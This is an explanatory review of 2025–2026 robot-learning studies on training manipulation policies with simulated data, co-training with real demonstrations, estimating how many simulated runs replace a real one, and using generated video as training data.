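All of these datasets depend on virtual objects, which people had mostly built or scanned. In *SimScale*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design the objects instead. For each category, such as mugs, one agent studies pictures on the internet and writes a program that can produce many versions by changing features such as height, width and handle shape. A second agent looks for common designs that the program cannot make, which in one case included mugs with rounded bodies. A third checks that the objects will work in a simulator, and rejects a mug whose handle is not a closed loop because nobody could hang it up.

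A person then steers a simulated robot through the task once. Another agent adapts the demonstration to each new shape, and conventional software adapts it to different starting positions. The team did this for three two-armed tasks: placing a pot on a cooktop, hanging a mug on a stand, and putting a phone charger in a drawer. Policies trained on 160 virtual objects and 16,000 simulated runs per task scored above 96% on all three tasks with real objects not used in training.

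For the pot task, the score is the share of trials that succeeded. The other two scores include partial credit, such as half a point for passing the mug from one hand to the other without hanging it. In a version of the experiment with 40 virtual objects, policies trained in simulation outscored policies trained on 60 real demonstrations per task by 30 percentage points. But 60 demonstrations covering three sets of objects is a small dataset by current standards, and a larger one would probably have narrowed the gap.

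The policies were trained without real demonstrations, but the simulator still needed measurements from the real robot. Dai and colleagues found that the manufacturer's figures for the weights of the arm's parts were inaccurate, so they measured the weights again. They also recorded how the real joints responded to commands and adjusted the simulated joints to match. This calibration takes much less work than collecting thousands of demonstrations and is needed only once per robot.

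A simulated demonstration can complete a task and still be poor training data. In the study, the team asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write programs that performed the tasks directly. The programs succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation, but policies trained on the resulting runs failed almost completely on the real robot. The programs paused at odd moments, moved at uneven speeds, and often reached for an object while the wrist camera couldn't see it. The runs still counted as successes because the object ended up in the right place, but a policy that relies on cameras could learn little from them.

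### Which kinds of variety help

Krishna attributed Ai2's success to the diversity of its simulations, but his team's experiments only partly support this. To find out what mattered, the team generated separate datasets of up to 50,000 runs of picking up an object, trained a policy on each dataset, and tested each policy 30 times on a real robot.

In *MolmoB0T*, policies improved when the number of runs rose from 10,000 to 50,000 with the same range of houses and objects. Going from 10 to 100 object classes helped in simulation but soon stopped helping on the real robot. Adding more houses made little difference in either. The paper suggests that even a few classes contain enough different shapes to teach picking, and that the pretrained vision-language model can already handle unfamiliar rooms.

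These experiments can't rule out a moderate benefit from variety. A policy that succeeds in 21 of 30 trials could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 85%. Each house also had several rooms, so even the smallest set was fairly varied. Picking up one object is the simplest of Ai2's tasks, so variety may matter more for harder ones.

Xue and colleagues' experiments with doors suggest that a small amount of visual variety brings most of the improvement. With no variation in appearance, their policy opened only 5% of the doors it had to pull towards itself. With varied lighting and a tenth of the available surface textures, it opened 77.5%, and using all the textures raised this only to 81%. Ai2's datasets may already have had enough variety that adding more would make little difference.

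Varied movements seem more useful than extra rooms. Tian and colleagues repeated a shorter version of their pretraining several times, leaving out one group of tasks each time, and tested each resulting model in simulation. Leaving out simple picking and placing, which made up 31% of the data, lowered the success rate in tidy scenes by only one percentage point. Leaving out tasks with hinges and slides, which made up 12%, lowered it by 2.5 points, and leaving out tasks that combine at least three skills lowered it by four.

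Variety in objects helps if the objects are realistic. Dai and colleagues compared their virtual objects with 40 per category that GPT-6 Astra designed without the checking agents. GPT-6 Astra's objects were more varied by an automatic measure of how different they looked, but some had misshapen bodies. Policies trained on GPT-6 Astra's set averaged 43% on the real robot, against 85% for those trained on the more realistic set. Practice on a wide range of unrealistic objects may be worse than practice on fewer, ordinary ones.

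### Whether adding real data helps

*Zero-HLM*, an October 2026 study of humanoids, did not find the improvement expected from mixing some real data into simulated data that works by itself. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) filmed real rooms with a smartphone, rebuilt them in a simulator, and steered a virtual Unitree G1 through each of three tasks 15 times. Software turned these runs into thousands of varied demonstrations. In the hardest task, the robot carries a basket in both hands, closes a cabinet door with its foot, and sets the basket on a stool.

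They trained the same pretrained model on different mixtures and ran 20 real trials of each task:

| Demonstrations per task | Full successes in 60 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 28 | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated | 26 | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 40 | 66.7% |
| 100 real and 400 simulated | 28 | 46.7% |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 32 | 53.3% |

The last mixture and 800 simulated demonstrations alone differ by only eight trials, so the real data may have done no harm, but it clearly did not add much.

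Yang and colleagues ran a small experiment to find out why. They collected 25 real demonstrations of picking up a banana from one part of a table and 25 simulated ones from another part. A policy trained only on the simulated set succeeded in four of five real trials in the part of the table it had practised on. Adding the real set to the training data lowered this to two of five. They then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot, recorded its camera images, and substituted these for the simulated images. The movements in the training data were unchanged, but the policy now succeeded in all ten trials across both parts of the table.

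So the simulated movements were fine, and the trouble came from combining simulated images with real ones. This fits Levine's warning that a model may learn simulated and real data as separate tasks. Ai2's policies avoided this problem because they were trained without real demonstrations. The Ai2 team also froze the part of the network that processes images, to keep it from adapting to quirks of the simulator. However, the experiment that mixed simulated and real images ran only five trials per condition, which is very little evidence, and its problem came from how the images looked, which better rendering might fix. When Yang and colleagues replaced conventional graphics with a method that builds the scene from photographs, full successes at one task rose from three in 20 to seven in 20.

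Mixing simulated and real data did help in another study. Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSim*, trained a robot to take objects out of a deep bin, where the arm can easily hit the sides. A version of π0 trained only on their simulated data succeeded in 75% of real trials, and one trained with a few dozen real demonstrations added succeeded in 95%. Both were tested on the same 20 starting arrangements, so the difference is four trials. The team also rebuilt the background from scans of the real place, so realistic images alone don't explain why the two studies disagree. The different tasks and proportions of real data may matter too.

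The phrase "no real data" needs qualifying in both studies, because their simulators copied places where the robot would later work. Yang and colleagues' policies coped with new starting positions and table layouts, succeeding in 69 of 100 trials, compared with 23 for policies trained on real demonstrations. However, only the simulated data covered those changes. The result is a good argument for simulation as a cheap way to extend real data to more situations, but it isn't evidence that the robot could do the same in a home the simulator hadn't copied.

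### Fitting parts together

Pushing a peg into a tight hole leaves little room for error, whereas a grip on a mug can be a few millimetres off and will usually still hold. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm without human demonstrations on three tasks that need this precision: inserting a peg, screwing a leg into a table and fitting a drawer into a dresser.

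Yin and colleagues started many of the simulated attempts partway through the task to give the robot some early successes. In some attempts the peg was already partly in the hole, and in others the gripper was holding the peg or was beside it as it lay on the table. The policy first learned to succeed from the easy starting points near the end of the task, then gradually from earlier ones. The same scoring rule worked for every task, so developers no longer had to design one for each.

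This policy relied on exact object positions, so the team used it to generate 80,000 runs and trained a second, camera-based policy on them.

| Task | Simulation, exact positions | Simulation, cameras | Real robot, cameras | Real robot, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 95% | 55% | 85% | 22% |
| Screw in a table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| Fit a drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% | 6% |

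Policies trained on 100 real demonstrations of each task succeeded about 2% of the time, so training in simulation worked far better than training on a small amount of real data. But transfer varied widely between tasks. The camera policy did better at inserting the peg on the real robot than in simulation, while its success at fitting the drawer fell from 84% to 15%, even though the drawer had looked like the task most likely to work based on the simulated results. Much of the loss on the other two tasks occurred inside the simulator, when the policy had to use cameras instead of exact positions, so incorrect physics did not cause that part of the loss.

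The peg result looks worse in the last column, which shows that the robot inserted the peg on the first try only 22% of the time. It usually dropped the peg or missed the hole, then picked it up and tried again. Recovering from mistakes is a useful skill, and the robot learned it in simulation without anyone demonstrating it, but a factory would want a higher first-try success rate.

More randomization may not be enough for these tasks. *ConCent* (2026) argues that varying friction and mass has fundamental limits if the simulator incorrectly models where and how the parts touch. Its method uses a real demonstration to find the important points of contact and builds the simulation around them. The paper notes that an earlier system, IndustReal, transferred assembly skills reliably but needed exact computer models of the parts and a target specified in advance. Those requirements are reasonable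 in a factory, where engineers designed the parts on a computer, but nobody has such models for everything in a kitchen.

Hands with fingers make contact harder still, because more surfaces touch the object at once. Some policies for them do transfer. *Dex-One2Many* (2026) varies mass, friction and sensor errors in simulation, and reports transfer with no real-world training. On the real robot, separate software uses two depth cameras to estimate each object's position and orientation and passes these to the policy, so simulated images don't have to look real. This method suits a rigid tool but not a crumpled shirt, which has no single position and orientation.

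### Cloth, food, liquids and touch

Tian and colleagues scanned 20 real garments for their dataset and modelled liquids as collections of particles. Eight of their 70 tasks involve garments or liquids. But the policies that folded real clothes had first trained on that task, and the ten tasks that worked without real data involved only rigid objects and objects with hinges or similar joints. Tian and colleagues say very delicate jobs, such as tying shoelaces or threading a needle, are difficult to reproduce in current simulators.

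Yin and colleagues, like the Ai2 team, left out soft objects. The food tasks in these tests were also easier than real cooking. Ai2's robots only had to put bananas and carrots into bowls and baskets. Making a sandwich worked half the time without real data, but Tian and colleagues class that task as picking and placing. None of the tests required a robot to cut a tomato or spread butter. These studies therefore provide little evidence about whether skills with soft materials transfer from simulation.

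Work on touch is a little further along. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports training a simulated five-fingered hand to control how hard it grips, then using the policy on a real hand without further training. Such a policy depends on the simulator getting contact forces roughly right. Most of the policies above use only cameras and joint readings, so they don't test whether simulated touch resembles real touch.

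### An experiment that would settle the question

No existing study compares simulation with a strong real-data alternative on the same tasks. Dai and colleagues compared it with 60 real demonstrations per task, Yang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues each compared it with 100, and Ai2 compared its policies with models built for a broader purpose. A fair test would train three copies of the same network: one on simulated data, one on thousands of real demonstrations of the same tasks, and one on both.

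The tasks should get harder to simulate, for example putting away a mug, inserting a plug, folding a towel and pouring a drink. People outside the project should choose the rooms, objects and camera positions after training ends, so that nobody can scan them or build them into the simulator. The testers should count first-try successes separately. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 70% one takes about 300 trials per policy, well above the 20 to 120 in most of these studies.

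If the copy trained on simulated data matched the real-data copy on every task, including the towel and the drink, the Ai2 team would be right that the main obstacle is a shortage of good simulations. If it matched the real-data copy on the mug but did worse from the plug onwards, simulation would let researchers reserve real data for the tasks that need it. The copy trained on both kinds of data would test Levine's claim about stronger models if the researchers trained every copy at two network sizes. He would expect the simulated data to help the larger network less.

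The experiment would need 7,200 trials to cover four tasks, three kinds of training data and two sizes of network. Dai and colleagues have already run more than 5,000.

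## How much real data a simulated demonstration replaces

A team that has recorded 50 demonstrations of a task can record 50 more, simulate a few thousand, or do some of each. The best choice depends on how many simulated demonstrations improve a policy as much as one more real one. Published results imply a number from about one to 25, and it usually rises as a team adds simulated demonstrations.

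### Training on a mixture

Roboticists call training one policy on both kinds of data co-training. The program measures the usual imitation-learning error separately for each kind. It then minimises a weighted sum:

L = α × L(simulated) + (1 − α) × L(real)

Here α is always the weight on simulated data, although some papers put the weight on real data instead. In practice the program applies it through sampling, so with α = 0.9 each training example has a 90% chance of coming from the simulator. Setting α to 1 gives zero-shot transfer. Dong and colleagues, whose bin-picking robot improved with a few dozen real demonstrations, set it slightly below 1.

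The weight matters because the two datasets usually differ greatly in size. Suppose a team has 20 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones. Pooling them gives an α of about 0.98. With α = 0.5, the program would draw each real demonstration 50 times as often as each simulated one, and the policy might memorise those 20 runs. With α = 0.999, only one draw in a thousand would be a real example.

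In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested these dataset sizes on a humanoid that moved a cup from a plate to a table. The robot succeeded 95% of the time with α = 0.99, but as little as 60% of the time with α between 0.995 and 0.999. An equal split also did worse than α = 0.99.

Teams normally find α, the real share, by trial and error. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for narrowing the search. If there are N real and M simulated demonstrations, and M is more than five times N, α should lie between N/(N + M) and √(N/M). For 50 real and 3,000 simulated demonstrations, that is between 1.6% and 13%. The paper recommends a larger real share if the simulator is a poor match for reality.

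### Defining the exchange rate

To work out what simulated data is worth, a team first needs a curve of success against the number of real demonstrations, with no simulation. Suppose a policy trained on R real and S simulated demonstrations does as well as one trained on R* real demonstrations alone. The simulated data was then worth R* − R real demonstrations, and:

exchange rate = S / (R* − R)

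A rate of 10 means that ten simulated demonstrations did the work of one real one, so lower is better. In the following invented example, a team starts with 50 real demonstrations and a 40% success rate, then adds simulated data in three batches:

| Simulated demonstrations in total | Success | Real demonstrations needed for the same success | Exchange rate overall | Exchange rate for the latest batch |
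|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 55% | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 65% | 150 | 10 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 72% | 200 | 33 | 80 |

Each batch replaces another 50 real demonstrations, but the batches contain 200, 800 and 4,000 simulated ones. The last column is the relevant one for a team deciding whether to simulate more.

Whether an exchange rate is good enough also depends on costs. Ai2 generated its simulated data for $2 to $5 per hour of robot experience. If an operator costs $20 an hour and the runs are equally long, simulation breaks even at 4 to 10 simulated demonstrations per real one. Including the price of the robot would favor simulation, while including the work of building the simulated task would favor real data. In the invented example, the first batch is worth its cost but the last is not.

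### What simulated runs add to a small real dataset

Maddukuri and colleagues, including Yuke Zhu and Ken Goldberg, collected 50 real demonstrations for each of three kitchen tasks and 20 for each of three humanoid tasks. They added two kinds of simulated data. One came from "digital cousins", simulations of the same task with similar objects and camera positions that don't copy the room exactly. The other came mostly from unrelated tasks in an existing collection. In both cases, people steered the simulated robot through each task a few dozen times, and software cut up the recordings and adapted the pieces to new object positions.

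Policies trained only on real data succeeded 45.3% of the time on average. Adding the existing collection raised this to 76.8%, adding the digital cousins raised it to 81.1%, and adding both raised it to 83.2%. Much of the gain came from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Without that task, the gain from using both sets falls from 38 percentage points to about 27. Training on 100 real door demonstrations instead of 50 also raised success on that task to 80%, so the original real dataset may have been only a little too small.

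On the cup task, the gains shrank as the team added more simulated demonstrations to 20 real ones. The humanoid succeeded 48% of the time with 20 simulated demonstrations, 85% with 200 and 95% with 1,000. Going from 20 to 200 added 37 points, while going from 200 to 1,000 added only 10. The 48% success rate was worse than the 65% from real data alone, probably because an α of 0.99 made the program train almost entirely on the 20 simulated demonstrations.

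Another of their tests gives a rough estimate of how many simulated demonstrations replace a real one. The humanoid had to pick up a Rubik's cube with its left hand, put it down, and use its right hand to put it in a basket. It succeeded 15% of the time with 50 real demonstrations, 30% with 100, and 50% with 50 real and 1,000 simulated ones. The simulated demonstrations therefore helped more than 50 extra real ones, which means that fewer than 20 of them replaced each real one. However, when the team instead used an existing collection of one-armed tasks, the robot tried to do the job with one arm and almost never succeeded, so no amount of that data would have replaced a real demonstration.

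In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied a single task in more depth. The group, led by Russ Tedrake at MIT, had a robot arm push a T-shaped block to a target position on a table. They combined 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones, tried several values of α, and tested each policy in 20 trials on the real robot.

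| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | slightly fewer |

A straight line between the real-only results suggests that 14 successes would take about 90 real demonstrations. The simulated data added to the first 10 therefore replaced about 80 real ones. That is about 6 simulated runs per real demonstration if the best policy used 500 simulated runs, and 25 if it used 2,000. With only 20 trials per policy, either figure could be well off.

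### Where the gains level off

Wei and colleagues could not run enough real trials to measure how success changes across the full range of simulated data, so they built a second simulator with different physics and lighting to stand in for the real world. This let them test each policy 200 times and use up to 4,000 demonstrations from the first simulator. The success rate rose as they added these demonstrations but eventually levelled off. It levelled off at a higher point when they added more demonstrations from the second simulator. They concluded that simulated data cannot replace real data.

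The policies' errors in predicting movements followed a power law, in which S is the number of runs from the first simulator and R the number from the stand-in:

error ∝ S^(−0.285) × R^(−0.587)

Doubling the "real" data cuts the error by about a third, and doubling the simulated data cuts it by about 18%. The simulated data has to grow about fourfold to match a doubling of the real data. The formula also implies that one more real demonstration reduces the error as much as (0.587 / 0.285) × S/R more simulated ones, or roughly twice the ratio of simulated to real data. With 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations, that is about 21 simulated ones. With 50 real and 4,000 simulated, it is about 165.

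A single exchange rate therefore can't describe a task, even if the simulator stays the same. The exponents apply only to this block-pushing setup, but whenever each kind of data has diminishing returns, one would expect each simulated demonstration to replace less real data as the share of simulation in the mixture grows.

To find out why success levels off, Wei and colleagues compared a policy's movements with the most similar examples in its training data. On the real robot, most of the movements resembled real demonstrations, even though the policy had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. The policy seemed to rely on simulated demonstrations mainly in situations the real ones did not cover. More simulated data adds little once those gaps are filled.

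Some studies have not reached this point. In *RoboMIND 2.0*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of policy on different mixtures of real and simulated data and tested them on physical robots. Raising the ratio of simulated to real data from one to one to five to one still helped two of them on the harder tasks. Success rose from 60% to 80% and from 30% to 50% for Diffusion Policy, a common imitation-learning method, and from 80% to 90% and from 50% to 70% for XR-1, a vision-language-action model. If each policy had ten trials, as in the project's other real-robot tests, these gains are only one or two extra successes. Five to one is also far below the 400 to one that Wei and colleagues reached with their two simulators.

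The third policy, an older method called ACT, improved on the two easier tasks but never succeeded on the two harder ones with any mixture of real and simulated data. When Hou and colleagues trained and tested ACT entirely in simulation, it succeeded in 33 and 18 of 50 trials on what appear to be the same two harder tasks. The simulated data was therefore good enough for ACT to learn from, but the skill did not carry over to the real robot. These two tasks give no exchange rate between simulated and real demonstrations, because neither kind raised ACT's success rate above zero.

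### How closely the simulation has to match

In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (October 2026) separated two ways in which simulated data can resemble real data: how well the simulated world matches the real cameras, objects and motors, and how closely the simulated robot moves like one that a person is steering. Their robot, which had a humanlike hand, had to pick objects off a moving conveyor belt and sort them by colour.

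The matched world used calibrated cameras, the measured weights of the objects and simulated motors adjusted to respond like the real ones. The unmatched world used ideal cameras, positions measured with a tape and standard values for the robot. The matched behaviour came from software that adapted human demonstrations to new situations, and the unmatched behaviour came from a program that planned its own grasps and movements.

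The next experiment combined 100 real demonstrations with about 1,500 simulated runs of each type. The policy trained only on real data succeeded in 52% of 50 trials. Adding fully matched simulation raised the success rate by 34 percentage points, to 86%, while adding roughly the same number of runs with neither match raised it by only 6, to about 58%. Matching the world added 18 points on average and matching the behaviour added 10.

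The gain from 52% to 86% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the 10-point gain for behaviour could be. Just over half of the trials used lighting, belt speeds or objects that appeared in the simulated data but not in the real demonstrations. Simulation had an advantage in those trials that more varied real demonstrations would have removed.

The task determines which parts of a simulation need to match the real world. In the block-pushing study, removing the difference in physics between the two simulators improved success by 15.5%. Maddukuri and colleagues found that adjusting the physics made no difference to success at moving a cup, but using the wrong camera position lowered it from 95% to 70%. A firmly gripped cup moves with the hand, whereas friction affects how a pushed block slides and turns.

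### Training in stages and adding human recordings

Small policies that learn one task seem to do better when trained on simulated and real data together than when trained on simulation first and real data afterwards. Wei and colleagues found this, and Lei and colleagues got the same result on three tasks, apparently in tests with a simulated stand-in for the real robot. On those three tasks, mixing the data gave success rates of 92.5%, 49.5% and 26%, compared with 77%, 21.5% and 22.5% for training in stages.

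In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation*, Fang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in two stages, first on a mix of 500 simulated runs and 500 human demonstrations per task, and then on 80 real robot demonstrations. In unfamiliar scenes, the policy succeeded 62.5% of the time across four two-armed tasks. Policies that skipped the first stage succeeded 8.8% of the time, and those that used only simulated or only human data in that stage succeeded at most 27.5% of the time.

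Simulation placed objects over a wider area than the other data, and including it improved performance most when objects were in positions the other data didn't cover. Human recordings showed real rooms with varied backgrounds. When Fang and colleagues removed that variety, success in a test with new backgrounds fell from 80% to 20%.

The team also kept separate image-processing layers for simulated and human footage. In a bowl-stacking test, success was 75% when the final stage started with the layers trained on human footage and 55% when it started with those trained on simulation, a difference of four trials in 20. This test compared which layers to reuse, not whether to train in stages. The team's main comparisons vary the data in the first stage but keep the order of the stages the same, so they do not contradict the finding that mixing works better for small policies.

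On the bowl task, eight real demonstrations after the first stage gave about the same success in unfamiliar scenes as 160 real demonstrations without it. Performance was still rising when the team reached 500 runs of either substitute. Because a human demonstration takes about a fifth as long to record as a robot one, the team also compared the approaches at equal collection time. Over eight hours, recording people for half of the time and adding simulation raised success by 45 points over recording only robots, though the comparison did not count simulation time.

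### The rates these studies imply

The table gives estimates, calculated from published results, of how much real data a simulated demonstration replaces. They are rough because each study tested training on real data alone at only a few dataset sizes.

| Study and task | Mixture | Real-only equivalent | Simulated runs per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maddukuri and colleagues, moving a cube with both hands | 50 real, 1,000 simulated | more than 100 | under 20 |
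| Wei and colleagues, pushing a block | 10 real, 500 or 2,000 simulated | about 90 | 6 or 25 |
| Fang and colleagues, stacking bowls in new scenes | 8 real, 500 simulated, 500 human | about 160 | 6.6, counting human runs as simulated |
| Liu and colleagues, sorting with a large pretrained model | 100 real, 1,500 simulated | 1,000 or more | 1.7 or less |
| Liu and colleagues, sorting with a small policy | 25 real, 75 simulated | about 100 | about 1 |

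The last two rows are the most favourable to simulation. In the first, the large model scored 90% with the mixture, at least as well as with 1,000 real demonstrations, but the trials again included conditions that only the simulated data covered. In the second, a generative model had made the simulated images look more realistic. Training on the mixture led to success in 17 of 24 trials, compared with 16 for training on 100 real demonstrations, so a difference of one or two trials could greatly change the estimate of how much real data a simulated demonstration replaces.

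*Teleoperation, Simulation, or Human Video?* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general "data utilization law" for comparing the sources. Shaip, a company that sells training data, cites what appears to be the same work in its guide *Robot Training Data Strategy* as finding that about eight simulated samples are worth one teleoperated sample on familiar tasks. This ratio is within the range in the table. But the power law from the pushing study suggests that such a ratio holds only for a particular mixture of simulated and real data. If a team already has 20 simulated runs for every real one, the next eight may not be worth another real demonstration.

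### Whether policies keep the two kinds of data apart

Levine expects stronger models to benefit less from simulation because they are better at telling it from reality. Policies do learn to tell the two apart. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess from a policy's internal activity whether the policy's input images were simulated or real. The classifier was right every time using activity from just after the image-processing layers, and 74% to 93% of the time using activity from just before the output. The policies kept this information almost to the output, which suggests that they used it to choose movements.

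In Wei and colleagues' experiments with two simulators, being able to tell the simulators apart helped the policy when their physics differed. Making the images look the same reduced success, and giving the policy a label that identified the simulator restored it. When the physics was also the same, matching the images improved success, because the policy no longer needed to act differently in each simulator.

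Lei and colleagues explain this with three cases. If a network represents simulated and real scenes in completely different ways, it learns nothing about one from the other. If it represents them identically, it can't adjust its movements to the real physics and may average the movements suited to each. Co-training works best between these extremes, when similar situations have similar representations but the network can still distinguish simulation from reality. In their policies, the representations of simulated and real data overlapped when plotted in two dimensions, yet a small classifier could separate them almost perfectly.

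The team also tested whether the overlap matters. Training the network to push real and simulated data further apart lowered average success from 52% to 47%. They then encouraged overlap and gave the policy a label for the kind of data. On three real tasks, with the best α for each, this raised successes from 46 to 63 out of 90, compared with 25 for training on real data alone. The simulated runs were the same, so the amount of real data a simulated run replaces depends on the training method as well as the data.

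These results weaken Levine's argument, since a policy can distinguish simulation from reality and still learn from both. But they don't refute his prediction about stronger models, because neither group compared networks of different sizes. Liu and colleagues come closest to testing that prediction. Fully matched simulation raised their small policy's success rate by 34 percentage points and their large pretrained model's by at least 26. The large model had less room to improve, and the difference between the two gains is well within the uncertainty of 50 trials. But matched simulation beat unmatched simulation by only 10 points for the large model, compared with 28 for the small policy. Pretraining may help a model ignore a simulation's errors while still learning from the parts that are accurate.

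### Multiplier, fixed amount or ceiling

For single tasks, the evidence suggests that adding simulation to a fixed amount of real data helps only up to a point. The gains shrank in both the cup and block-pushing results, and the block-pushing study kept adding simulated data until they stopped. A broad policy that has to work in thousands of places has many more gaps to fill, so it could keep improving with much more simulation, but nobody has measured where its gains would stop.

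The other question is whether the same simulated dataset becomes more valuable as the real dataset grows. Its value should grow if simulation multiplies real data and stay the same if simulation adds a fixed amount. In the block-pushing trials, 10 real demonstrations with simulation did about as well as 90 without, and 50 did about as well as 140. The simulated data was worth about 80 and then 90 real demonstrations, which looks more like a fixed amount. However, the policy trained on 50 real demonstrations and simulation had an almost perfect score, and at that level a single trial changes the estimate considerably. The power law for prediction error instead implies a multiplier, roughly proportional to the square root of the number of simulated runs.

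Suppose a policy trained on 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations does as well as one trained on 150 real ones. A team could then train on 200 real demonstrations with the same simulated set. The result should match 600 real demonstrations if simulation multiplies the value of real data, or 300 if it adds a fixed amount. To test for a ceiling, the team could train on the original 50 real demonstrations with 10,000 simulated ones. If the policy had already reached a ceiling, it would still perform like one trained on 150 real demonstrations.

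The team would have to measure how a policy trained only on real data performs as the number of demonstrations rises to 600. Recording that many would take about 20 hours at two minutes each. The team would also need a harder task than pushing a block, because the policy trained only on real data in that study had a perfect score after 150 demonstrations.

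## Whether generated video adds anything the robot data lacked

A video model can generate any number of robot clips, but the clips can't contain facts about the world that were missing from everything the model received. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

I(W; G) ≤ I(W; D)

Here W is the state of the world, D is everything that went into the model, G is what it generates, and I(W; G) measures how much information G contains about W. Levine makes an informal version of this claim, that a system can't learn anything new about the world from experience it creates for itself.

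However, D includes more than robot data. Most of these models trained on web video first, and someone has to supply a starting image and an instruction. A policy can also improve without new information, for example by seeing a familiar movement against many backgrounds and learning to ignore the background. If generated clips help a robot untie a shoe, the help could therefore have come from several places:

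| Possible source | In the shoelace example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Video from outside the robot data | The model has seen people pull bows apart | Generate the clips with a model that never saw such video |
| Recombination | A familiar pull appears against a new background | Compare with cheap edits to the real runs, such as changed colours |
| Filtering | A checker discards clips in which the lace passes through itself | Train on the unfiltered clips as well |
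| New input from people | Someone photographs a different shoe or steers the generated robot | Spend the same effort on real demonstrations |

### New motions from generated clips

DreamGen is the best evidence that generated clips can teach a robot a motion its operators never demonstrated. Jang and colleagues tested the GR1 humanoid on 14 new kinds of action, including pouring, ironing and using a vacuum cleaner. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 policy averaged a score of 11.2% after training on 2,884 pick-and-place runs. It averaged 43.2% after training only on generated clips, 50 per task. The scores include partial credit, such as half a point for picking up the bottle in the pouring task, so the policy trained on pick-and-place runs scored above zero even though it could only pick things up.

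The gains varied a lot between tasks. The score rose from 0% to 90% for hitting a keyboard and from 0% to 55% for vacuuming, but reached only 20% for ironing and 10% for closing a lunchbox.

The team also photographed ten new places and generated clips set in them, although the video model's training footage of the robot came from only one laboratory. Policies trained on these clips averaged 28.5% across 13 tasks, while the policy trained on the original runs scored zero.

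The photographs showed what the new places looked like. The pick-and-place runs don't show how to use a vacuum cleaner, so that motion probably came from web video. It could also have come partly from GR00T N1, which had already trained on other robot data. Repeating the experiment with a video model that had never seen web video would separate the two sources, but Jang and colleagues did not report that comparison.

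Generated clips helped with familiar tasks when real data was scarce. With 10 to 25 real demonstrations per task, adding clips raised average success from 37% to 46.4% on the GR1, from 23% to 37% on a Franka arm, and from 21% to 45.5% on the SO-100, a cheap arm. In a simulated kitchen, each tenfold increase in generated runs brought about the same gain, up to 240,000 runs.

Part of the kitchen gain may come from real demonstrations that the policy never saw. The video model had trained on 1,200 human demonstrations, while the policy in the smallest experiment had only 720 runs of its own. The generated runs could therefore have passed on information from the unseen demonstrations, even if the video model had learned nothing useful from the web.

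### New scenes for familiar tasks

In *GeniWorld*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a policy less sensitive to its surroundings. They recorded 25 real demonstrations of each of four tasks on a clear table: moving a bowl, folding a towel, placing a mug and opening a drawer. Their video model receives a rendered picture of the robot's arms at each moment instead of a list of joint positions. Because the pictures already show where the arms will be, the model mainly has to predict how the objects respond.

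The team created new scenes by using image editors to move or replace objects and add clutter in the starting photographs. They then either replayed recorded movements in the edited scene or had a person steer the generated robot, with the picture updating about eight times a second. This produced 130 runs per task, half with new object positions and half with more varied changes.

Adding all of them raised the success of a π0 policy from 40.8% to 69.0%. The four changed conditions alone average 66%, so the overall figure appears to include the original, unchanged table. The breakdown says more about where the gain came from:

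| Change in the test | Real data plus new positions | Real data plus varied scenes | Real data plus both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions | 62.5% | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| Clutter | 38.8% | 63.8% | 72.5% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 42.5% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Lighting | 35.0% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

Each set of generated runs helped most with the kind of change it contained. This suggests that much of the new information came from the image editors, which can depict many different mugs and tables, and from the operators, who supplied new movements. The edited photographs would still have been little use without the video model to show how the objects would respond. But the operators could have recorded real demonstrations on a rearranged table instead, and Gu and colleagues did not compare the generated runs with such demonstrations.

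### Generated pictures with real movements

In *RynnWorld-Teleop*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran two of the tests that other studies omit. Their "digital teleoperation" system generates video of a robot copying an operator's hand movements. They trained three policies on different data and gave each 35 real trials on each of four two-armed tasks. One training set paired the real runs with copies that differed only in brightness and colour.

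| Policy | 300 generated | 300 real | 300 real and 300 recoloured | 300 real and 300 generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 54.3% | 78.6% | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| π0.5 | 64.3% | 82.9% | 87.1% | 89.3% |
| π0 | 64.3% | 77.1% | 82.1% | 86.4% |

Recolouring requires almost no resources and gave 54% to 88% of the improvement that generated video gave. In task-by-task comparisons, generated video did better than recolouring in seven cases, worse in one and equally well in four. Five of the seven wins were by a single trial. The largest was by four trials in 35, for π0 placing a lid on a box.

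In their other test, Zhao and colleagues left out the stage in which the model trained on about 105 million frames of first-person human video before training on robot data. The generated runs became much less accurate, and adding them to the real data lowered π0's success rate to 71.1%, below its rate with real data alone. So human video was necessary for making usable clips, but this doesn't show that it taught the policy anything new about boxes and lids.

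The policies trained only on generated data also depended on real robots. Each generated run started from the first frame of a real run and used its recorded movements. The program also gave the model a new frame from the real robot's camera every 81 frames, or about five seconds. The policies therefore learned from real movements paired with generated pictures, and using generated pictures instead of real ones lowered their performance by 13 to 24 percentage points.

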